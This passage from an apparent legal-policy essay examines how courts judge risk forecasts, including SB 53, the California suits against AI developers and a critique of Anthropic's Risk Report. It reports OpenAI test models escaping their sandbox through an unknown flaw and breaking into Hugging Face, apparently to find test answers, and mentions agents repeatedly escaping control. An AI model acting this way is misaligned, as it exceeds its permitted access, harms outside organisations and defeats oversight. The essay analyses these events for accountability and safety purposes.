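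Agencies did better after *Seven County*, winning 11 of the 12 later decisions outright and partly winning the other. By subtraction, they had won 11 of 19 (58%) earlier in the year. If the chance of winning had not changed, luck alone would produce an improvement this large about 5% of the time, so the ruling probably helped. FERC cases made up a larger share of the later decisions, but the pattern holds without them, with wins rising from seven of 15 to seven of eight. Most of these agencies had finished their studies before the ruling, so the improvement is better evidence of a change in how judges ruled than of better forecasts.

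Agencies won outright in 10 of 12 cases (83%) over full impact statements and 9 of 15 (60%) over short assessments. This is weak evidence that writing the longer document helps an agency in court, because chance alone would produce a gap this large in favor of full statements about 19% of the time.

### Whether the forecasts come true

A win in court shows that a judge found the forecast reasonable. Checking whether it was accurate requires measuring the outcome years later, and few researchers have done this on any scale.

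*Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) checked 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements. Fewer than a third were clearly accurate. Few were clearly wrong either, largely because many were too vague to be disproved. A forecast that a dam will have "some effect" on fish, for instance, would be consistent with almost any outcome.

Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia*, avoided that problem by scoring only testable numerical predictions. Their average accuracy was 44%, on a scale where 50% means that the real impact was half or twice the predicted one. Predictions were less accurate when the harm turned out worse than expected, averaging 33% compared with 53% for the rest.

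Both studies are decades old, and modern models may well do better. The studies also cover only projects with suitable measurements, and those projects may not be typical. Neither study compared forecasts challenged in court with unchallenged ones, so they can't show whether court review affects accuracy.

The court cases suggest that assessors also struggle to predict what people will do. The seatbelt and nuclear-repository forecasts both failed for this reason, and an agency's engineering expertise would not have prevented either mistake. But two famous cases are not a representative sample.

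Even perfect records would do little to show whether a forecast of a rare disaster was accurate. If each of the 94 American reactors has a one-in-100,000 chance of a severe accident every year, the country should expect one about every 1,060 years. If the true chance were ten times higher, the probability of twenty years without an accident would still be 83%, compared with 98% under the official figure. Twenty accident-free years are therefore hardly any evidence for one figure over the other, so judges have to look at the reasoning behind the forecast instead.

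### More thought or more pages

Supporters of judicial review say it makes agencies think harder, while critics say it makes them write longer, more defensive documents. Kavanaugh took the critics' side in *Seven County*, though he cited no study on the point.

Historians whom Dobkin cites found that the earliest environmental reviews were typically under ten pages. Reviews grew longer after the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1971 that people could sue over them. An environmental assessment is meant to be short, but the one for New York City's congestion charge ran to nearly 4,000 pages. New Jersey still sued, arguing that the project needed a full EIS.

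Lawsuits are only one explanation for the growing length of impact statements. In the same period, the White House told agencies to cover more impacts, compare more alternatives and consult the public more. Congress tried to reverse the trend in 2023 by limiting most impact statements to 150 pages, but the limit excludes appendices, so an agency that fears a lawsuit can move material there.

The best evidence that review makes agencies think harder is what they did after losing in court, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new work on leaks and the workplace safety agency's estimate of leukemia deaths from benzene. Both improved the forecasting itself, but they took time. The second attempt to lower the benzene limit came nine years after the first, and by the agency's own figures, some workers probably died because of the delay.

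Both claims were true of the Commission's second study, which was longer and better. It is unclear how often longer studies reflect more careful thinking. An agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to answer every possible objection, including trivial ones, and readers may then struggle to find the two or three assumptions that matter. The agency also has a reason to keep its predictions vague, because a judge can't easily fault a forecast with no definite claims. Culhane and his colleagues found plenty of vagueness, but they could not tell whether fear of judges had caused it.

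A better test would compare the accuracy of similar forecasts before and after courts began to review them closely, or between regions with strict judges and regions with lenient ones. *Seven County* offers a chance to do this, because it has required judges everywhere to be more deferential since May 2025. Researchers would need agencies to state measurable predictions now and record the results later. Courts generally can't require that, because *Vermont Yankee* bars them from adding procedures that the law doesn't contain. Congress or the agencies would have to require it instead.

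## How an AI company's risk assessment reaches a court

Anyone who wants an American court to examine an AI company's risk assessment has to rely mainly on state law. Congress has passed nothing like the EU's AI Act, and the APA covers only government agencies. A few states have laws on frontier models, but these give private citizens little or no power to sue. The California suits of November 2026 therefore use much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

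### What the state laws require

California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Partly because of the controversy over it, later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's version, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

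SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. Large developers must also follow their own frameworks. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

Good faith alone is not enough for the exception, so a court would have to examine the company's evidence. Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and a later study finds that it can. If the company relied on sound tests, the exception should protect it. But if it ignored a second set of tests suggesting that the model could help, its statement was probably not reasonable, even if its managers sincerely believed it. This inquiry resembles asking whether an agency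 overlooked an important aspect of a problem, except that the judge would not owe the company any deference.

The ban covers only what a developer says about a risk, so a developer that truthfully reports a 5% chance of catastrophe has not violated it. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. In this it resembles NEPA, which requires an informed decision but not a safe one. The duty to follow a framework goes further, but it holds a developer only to the limits it sets for itself.

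New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates similar duties, most of which begin in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California gives them 15 days. Its penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the three laws as closely related.

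### A break-in that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, so that the measurement would be accurate, and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

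Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

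The second reason is less certain than the first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. That category doesn't require an injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce deception. OpenAI had designed its test to produce hacking, but KQED points out that nobody had told the models to leave the test environment. A prosecutor could argue that the exclusion covers only the behavior under test. The prosecutor would still have to show that exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving OpenAI and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the episode.

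If a catastrophe has never happened, near misses are the main way to tell whether an estimate of its probability is too low. A law that requires reports only after an injury leaves them out. Even when California does require a report, the developer sends it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and need not tell the public, so an outsider checking the developer's forecast may never learn of incidents that contradict it.

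### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conditions that harm a considerable number of people. Neither law requires him to show a personal injury. He wants an injunction, civil penalties and an order to end the alleged nuisance.

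None of the allegations has been proved. According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring. Bonta says these assurances were misleading, and that the company broke its internal policies and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

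In July, OpenAI presented the episode as a test that went wrong unexpectedly. The company said the episode showed that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, its protections during evaluations, and its monitoring of internal tests. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The court had apparently made no rulings by early December.

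The claim about misleading assurances is probably the easiest for a judge to handle, because the judge can compare what OpenAI told people about its sandboxes with what its engineers knew, without estimating any future risk. Bonta also avoids SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, since the Unfair Competition Law has no such exception. OpenAI might reply that the legislature meant the newer, more specific law to settle what AI companies may say. But in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another law shields a business from an unfair-competition claim only if that law bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does not clearly permit a developer to mislead people or to let its agents attack another company.

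The older law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so it takes 400 violations to match the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a violation. If a court counted each customer who saw a misleading statement separately, the total could be far larger than anything SB 53 allows.

The nuisance claim comes closer to a dispute about a forecast. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can answer that nobody knew about the flaw in its package service, but that answer is weaker because the models were so good at finding unknown flaws, the ability being tested. The company could have predicted that they might find a flaw without knowing which one.

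The figure of 80 incidents is harder to interpret. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 test runs would be a rate of 8%, while 80 in ten million would be one in 125,000. The gas-train case had the same problem, since 14 damaged tank cars meant little without the size of the fleet. The incidents may also range in severity from an attack on another company to an agent briefly opening a forbidden file. OpenAI knows how many tests it ran and what happened in each. In a lawsuit the state can demand that information, whereas a challenger to an agency's decision normally gets only the administrative record.

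A judge could also consider evidence that emerged after July. The state says OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks, including one on a foreign government's health database. Those incidents can help show that the danger continues, which matters for an injunction, but they can't show what the company should have foreseen before the first attack.

California courts have ordered companies to pay for preventing future harm from a nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to inspect old houses for lead paint and make them safer, to protect children who had not yet been poisoned. That harm was easier to predict than the next escape by an AI agent, because the paint was already on the walls and doctors knew what lead does. The victim of an AI agent's escape could be almost any organization with a computer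 network.

Like California, Florida is in court, where it has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### A suit based on the companies' own warnings

Four advocacy groups had filed a broader suit in the same court on November 12. In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating the Unfair Competition Law and ask for an injunction. One of the groups, Public Citizen, lost the 2008 case about car safety because it could not show enough added risk to its members.

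Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed for the groups, begins with attacks that have already happened, then quotes the defendants on the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent the harm. These allegations are also unproven, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December.

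Most challengers in earlier cases argued that a forecast was too low, but these plaintiffs largely accept the defendants' forecasts and argue that nobody may lawfully run such a risk. They therefore avoid the difficulty Wagner faced in the collider case, where the machine's operators denied the danger. A company's own statements are usually admissible against it, and a judge can hardly dismiss a fear as speculative when the defendant's chief executive shares it.

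The statements are weaker evidence than they look. Amodei's 25% is an estimate for AI as a whole, not for Anthropic or any particular practice that a court could forbid. Suppose the overall risk would fall from 25% to 24% if one company stopped. An injunction against that company would remove only a twenty-fifth of the risk. Suing five leading developers at once partly answers this objection, but a California court would find it difficult to control developers in China. Several of the quotations also come from interviews and essays, and the speaker may not have based the figure on any analysis.

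The suit could also discourage candor. If a frank estimate becomes the main evidence against whoever published it, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving estimates. McGarity and Wagner describe the same effect on the EPA's candor about its models. SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to be candid, but they can also comply with it by being vague.

Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. An advocacy group can meet that test if it had to divert staff time or money from its other work to counter the practice. The California Supreme Court accepted this in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The spending must serve a mission the group already had, and the cost of the lawsuit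 doesn't count. Federal standing law is much stricter. In the mifepristone case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the medical associations, holding that an organization can't establish standing simply by spending money to oppose the defendant's actions.

A group can therefore sue in a California court without showing how likely a catastrophe is. An estimate of that likelihood still matters when the judge decides whether the practice is unfair and whether to stop it. California judges may also decline to issue an injunction under this law if it would require them to decide complicated policy questions better suited to a legislature or regulator. Whether five companies may keep developing frontier AI is a very large policy question, so the plaintiffs have a better chance with a narrow order, such as one that forbids testing hacking agents on any machine with a route to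 the internet.

Private plaintiffs might also use SB 53 indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law lets them sue over a business practice that breaks another statute, sometimes even if that statute gives them no right to sue. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but a private plaintiff may still be able to sue for an injunction alone. If courts allow such suits, advocacy groups could ask a judge to decide whether a developer's published risk assessment was misleading.

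### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed bringing these disputes under a federal regulator. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026. By early December, three larger proposals were under discussion. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

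| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Release of a model | No binding federal safety standards | Needs approval | Must meet government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

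The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on July 23. Trahan has since revised it without its original Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte. The July version would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk, but the revised bill allows state rules that are stronger than its own.

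The July version has the most detailed provisions on courts. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure had several steps:

1. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.
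2. The provisional order would expire after 45 days.
3. A final order would require a full written finding and would expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. The company could ask for a fast hearing within the government, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.
5. The company could then go to the federal trial court in Washington, and from there to the D.C. Circuit. No other court could hear the case.

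Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster itself can be years away. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which the bill does not express as a probability. The Secretary could therefore act on evidence that would fail the test in *Clapper*, where the harm itself had to be certainly impending, and perhaps on evidence too weak for a private plaintiff to win an injunction.

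Putting the burden of proof on the Secretary helps the company at the hearing but may matter less in court. Unless the bill sets a different standard, a judge would probably ask only whether the Secretary's finding was reasonable and had enough support in the record. Suppose the company's experts put the chance of a catastrophe within a year at one in 10,000 and the government's put it at one in 100. At the hearing, the government has to show why its figure is better. If the hearing officer accepts the government's figure, the judge would generally not overturn that choice. The short deadlines make the hearing more important, because a 90-day order could expire before a court ruled on it, though judges sometimes decide such cases anyway if the same dispute is likely to recur.

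People who think the Secretary is too lenient would have almost no way to challenge that in court. The bill authorizes emergency orders but doesn't require them, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to use its enforcement powers. As in the EU, most cases would come from companies that wanted less regulation.

The July text also contains a test for how much risk is acceptable. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is one in 25, the expected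 loss is $40 billion and the model fails. Experts could easily disagree about that chance by more than a factor of four, so the result would depend on which organization the developer hired.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, goes further by requiring approval before release, as drug law does.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

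The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability doesn't depend on fault, a court could order OpenAI to compensate a company in Hugging Face's position without deciding whether OpenAI's risk assessment had been reasonable. That would give developers a financial reason to forecast accurately. The incentive is weaker for the largest harms, because a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe and, according to Anthropic, insurers might not be able to either.

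### Why a company gets no deference

Courts defer to an agency partly because it has expertise. They also defer because Congress gave it the power to decide, because it has to follow procedures, publish its reasons and act within its statute, and because voters can replace the officials who run it. An AI company may know far more about its models than any regulator does, but it has no legal authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, and it earns money from the product it is assessing. A judge can treat the company's risk report as evidence, and often as good evidence, but has no legal duty to prefer it to the opinion of a qualified outside expert.

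Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance of a damaging escape during a series of tests. An escape would cost other companies $100 million, and a safer sandbox would cost $3 million. On the developer's estimate, the expected damage is $1 million, so the sandbox isn't worth buying. An outside expert estimates the chance at 5%, which raises the expected damage to $5 million and makes the sandbox worth buying. A California judge who finds the expert more convincing can conclude that the developer was careless. But if a federal regulator had considered both estimates and reasonably adopted the 1%, a court reviewing its approval would normally have to accept that figure.

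The company can still win without deference, because the plaintiffs have the burden of proof. If the experts are so divided that the judge can't tell which side is right, the plaintiffs lose, much as they would if the judge had deferred. Deference therefore matters most when there is good evidence on both sides, and least under deep uncertainty.

Under a licensing law, the developer would probably have the burden of satisfying the regulator before release, so uncertainty would count against approval. If the regulator approved the release, courts would defer to that decision, and anyone challenging it would be at a disadvantage where the evidence was uncertain. The challenger would also need standing in federal court, which is harder to establish than in California's courts, and the judge would probably see only the regulator's record. An approval could therefore make a weak risk assessment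 harder to challenge than it is today. Licensing might also improve the assessment, because the regulator would have to examine it and explain any approval. The overall effect would depend largely on whether the regulator had enough skilled staff to find the assessment's weaknesses.

Courts would defer to the regulator's decision, but not to everything the regulator relied on. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, private organizations would do the testing. Their reports would be no more binding on a court than the company's own, unless a government official considered them and adopted their conclusions. An official who approved every report without reading it could be challenged for failing to examine the problem.

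An approval would not necessarily end suits under state law, since none of the three bills overrides stronger state rules. A developer could still argue that the federal government had clearly permitted the release, which might defeat an unfair-competition claim under *Cel-Tech*. Congress could also decide to override state law. The Supreme Court blocked the Roundup suits on that ground, after the EPA had approved the weedkiller's label without a cancer warning. For someone injured by an AI system, a clause overriding state law could matter more than any rule about deference.

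### Whether industry standards fill the gap

Courts could end up deferring to companies indirectly, by relying on industry practice. A judge who can't evaluate a sandbox may ask whether other developers use the same kind, and treat a company that follows common practice as reasonable. Courts often use the profession's customs in a similar way to decide what counts as proper care in medical malpractice cases. Legislators encourage attention to industry practice in AI. The July FRONTIER text would require large developers to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" into their frameworks, and SB 53 has a similar requirement.

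American courts usually give ordinary businesses less credit for following custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had no working radios, so they missed warnings of a storm and lost the coal barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners of these two responsible. He wrote that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

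Custom in frontier AI looks more like custom among the tugs than custom in medicine. Doctors' customs come from a large profession with long experience of what harms patients, while those in frontier AI come from a handful of competing companies that have had a few years to learn which precautions work. These companies' standards can also fall at the same time. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development as they neared certain danger points. If common practice were a complete defense, each company that weakened its promises would make it easier for the next to justify doing the same. The defense would be especially weak in the *Irreplaceable* case, where the plaintiffs are suing most of the leading American developers over what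 they all do.

Standards are still useful to a judge, particularly against a company that falls below them. If four developers test hacking agents on machines with no internet connection and the fifth does not, the fifth should have to explain why. A judge can also compare a company's conduct with its own framework, and Bonta's claim that OpenAI broke its internal policies calls for that comparison. Meeting a standard should count for less if the company helped write it or if nobody has checked whether it prevents accidents.

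## A frontier AI risk report put through the tests

A judge deciding whether a developer acted reasonably will probably start with the developer's own account of the risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its latest full account, the *Risk Report* (2026), on August 14, 2026. It covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about biological weapons suits the older tests best, because courts have long dealt with safeguards against rare disasters.

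The tests for agencies do not bind Anthropic, but a judge applying SB 53's good-faith exception would ask similar questions about the company's statements on risk.

### What Anthropic argues

Anthropic worries about two kinds of attacker. An individual or small group with little money might use Claude to make a known weapon, and a better-equipped group might use it to create a new one that does far more damage than COVID-19. The first edition of the report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, called the first risk "very low but not negligible" and the second low but substantially uncertain. In August the company summed up the biological risk as low but not negligible, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

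1. Claude may significantly help people who want such weapons, but it cannot replace the scarce experts they would need to create a new one.
2. For a new weapon to cause a catastrophe, somebody has to try to make it, succeed, and release it. Anthropic considers each step unlikely.
3. Filters block dangerous conversations, and testers keep looking for ways around them.
4. When Anthropic learned that some filters had been off, it searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

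The evidence on Claude's abilities comes from realistic biology tasks, comparisons with experts, experts' impressions, and "uplift trials", which compare people who have the model with people who don't.

The last step concerns the largest gap that Anthropic admits. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that switched off the filters also kept the traffic out of every review system. Many vendors that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker.

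### Which dangers the report covers, and for how long

In August Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In the terms of the seatbelt case, the report had entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. An agency might answer that nothing in its record mentioned the platforms, but that answer would be weaker for Anthropic because the open route ran through its own systems and its own setting had created it.

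The August report covers the platforms, and Anthropic now rates the risk in February as low instead of very low. Anthropic also writes that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A judge would want to know what the company did about this. The best answer would be a complete list of the ways people can access its models, with a test showing that the filters work on each.

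The report also has to address future developments. It covers the period to July 15 and includes an unreleased model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's previous best. But on August 7, Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5, a public model. The change cut the number of biology conversations blocked by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic aimed to stop blocking harmless work, and the filters still blocked areas such as virology.

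The size of the cut is weak evidence about safety. In an invented example, the old filters blocked 10,000 conversations a week, 20 of them dangerous. If Anthropic removed only mistaken blocks, the new filters would still catch all 20. If it removed blocks at random, about 17 of the 20 would get through. A forecast that relies on the old filters therefore needs evidence about the new ones, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed evidence about older fuel pools in *New York v. NRC*.

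### Probability and consequence

Anthropic does better here than many agencies have, because it gives numbers for each step toward a new weapon. As thezvi reports them, a given group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying, an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and the resulting weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being released, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for a single group. The overall estimates run from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, ten times as high at both ends, which is what ten such groups would produce.

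The report also says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and predicts that a new weapon would do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. The high-end probability of one in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year, so the expected damage would be about twice that of the COVID-19 example. At the low end it would be 400 times smaller.

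The word "low" has to cover that whole range, and thezvi doubts that the company's ratings have strict definitions. In the glyphosate case, the judges could compare the EPA's label with the agency's written definition of it. Without a definition, neither a judge nor anyone inside the company can easily say that a rating of "low" contradicts the evidence.

Several of the estimates also look optimistic to thezvi, who points out that Anthropic thinks some groups are probably already trying and that dangerous organisms have escaped by accident before. A more basic objection is that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. To judge Claude's contribution, a court would need the calculation done both with and without Claude.

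Even that comparison could be misleading. If every leading developer sells a similar model, each can say that its own adds almost no risk, much as the EPA now says of emissions from new American cars. Anthropic addresses this by considering both the risk it adds and the risk there would be if every developer behaved as it does, and courts should ask for both figures.

### Tests and real use

In the *Chemical Manufacturers* case, the EPA lost because it could not connect its model of a gas to a chemical that is usually a solid. Anthropic faces a similar difficulty in relating a test of Claude to what a real attacker would do, as one of its earlier uplift trials shows. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources,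 and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

A real project would take much longer than two days, so the trial could understate what a patient group would gain. It could also overstate the danger, because people who can write a good plan may still fail at the laboratory work. A trial with groups this small can also easily miss a real difference. Suppose two of ten people without Claude wrote a workable plan and five of ten people with it did. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in Claude's favor about 17% of the time, so a cautious statistician would not call it a real effect, although it might well be one.

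The August report cites a study of 2025 models that found a 1.42-fold uplift. An average like that can hide the most important effects. Making ten experts 42% faster may barely change the danger, but letting one person do something previously impossible could change it a great deal. Anthropic also argues that a single conversation is unlikely to help much because the model has poor strategic judgment. But thezvi replies that a group that already has a strategy may be stuck on one technical problem that a single answer might solve.

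Developers often rely on tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help past a filter, and all fail. The 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is then about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The same limit would apply to the rate of a side effect that never appeared in a drug trial of 3,000 people.

If attackers then make ten million similar attempts, 10,000 would get through at a rate of one in 1,000. The true number could be zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000. The developer would need three million clean trials to show with the same confidence that no more than about ten would get through.

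It also matters whether the trials were independent. If the testers used 30 tricks and tried each one 100 times with small changes in wording, they may have learned little more than they would from 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the success rate would then be about one in ten, or up to a million successes in ten million attempts.

Anthropic's search of the unfiltered conversations is a real example of the same problem. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found nothing clearly concerning.

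If the 30 came from those 378, finding no misuse among them is still consistent with as many as 34 bad transcripts in the whole group. This was also the wrong group of transcripts to check only in part. According to The Next Web, the report says in a footnote that an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. Somebody in that role could have asked dangerous questions as part of the job. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a small task for a company of Anthropic's size, and a judge could fairly ask why nobody did it.

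### Safeguards as support

Much of the argument depends on the filters, since Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help an attacker. The company's product range shows this reliance. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Organizations must apply to use Mythos. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for biology and hacking.

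In *Beyond Nuclear*, the D.C. Circuit let the Commission use its oversight to support one assumption in a detailed study. A safeguard that supports most of the conclusion needs more evidence of its own. Anthropic has some, because it pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and fixes the ones it learns about. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests the filters. In thezvi's reading of the report, the institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. That is a good reason to keep the institute involved, but also to give less weight to a clean result from Anthropic's own testers.

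The 11 months without filters are a different kind of failure, because nobody had to get around them. In a similar incident, an outsider told Anthropic in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. For about two weeks, the contractors could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biology filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but its own monitoring had not detected it.

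The FDA was faulted over mifepristone for relying on a lack of reports after it had ended a duty to report. Anthropic's position is better, since it searched the original conversations, which it could do only because it had kept them.

A second invented example shows why such gaps matter more than ordinary errors. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance that its model contributes to a major attack at one in a million, and its own limit is one in 10,000. It has a margin of 100. Now suppose it left something out:

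| What the developer left out | Effect on the risk | New yearly chance | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new version helps attackers more | 5 times higher | 1 in 200,000 | 20 |
| The filters, which stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, are off | 1,000 times higher | 1 in 1,000 | None; ten times over the limit |

The filters might be off on only one route to the model. If 1% of dangerous requests took that route, the risk would be about 11 times higher, and some of the margin would remain. At 10%, it would be about 101 times higher, with no margin left. The share of ordinary traffic on the unfiltered route is a poor guide to the share of dangerous requests, because attackers who discover the route will move to it.

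### Answers to reviewers

An agency may prefer its own experts to outside critics, but it has to answer the critics. No outside reviewer appears to have examined the biology argument at Anthropic's request. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, has been able to request an external review since April 2026 but did not request one for the August report.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed other parts. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined the February claim that the risk from automated research was very low and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining how they differ. That makes it easier for a court to see whether a company fixed a problem or merely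 persuaded the reviewer to soften the wording.

The second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much more limited and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a judge would give more weight to a review that the company could not veto.

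Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 to check the misalignment section against internal documents and messages. The review, which took the model 24 minutes, described the section as candid overall but one part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and published the section without addressing them in more detail. A court would not treat a Claude model as an independent expert on Claude, but a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly quote Anthropic's agreement. It would have been safer to delay publication and revise the section, or to explain why the criticism did not affect the rating.

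### The company's own framework

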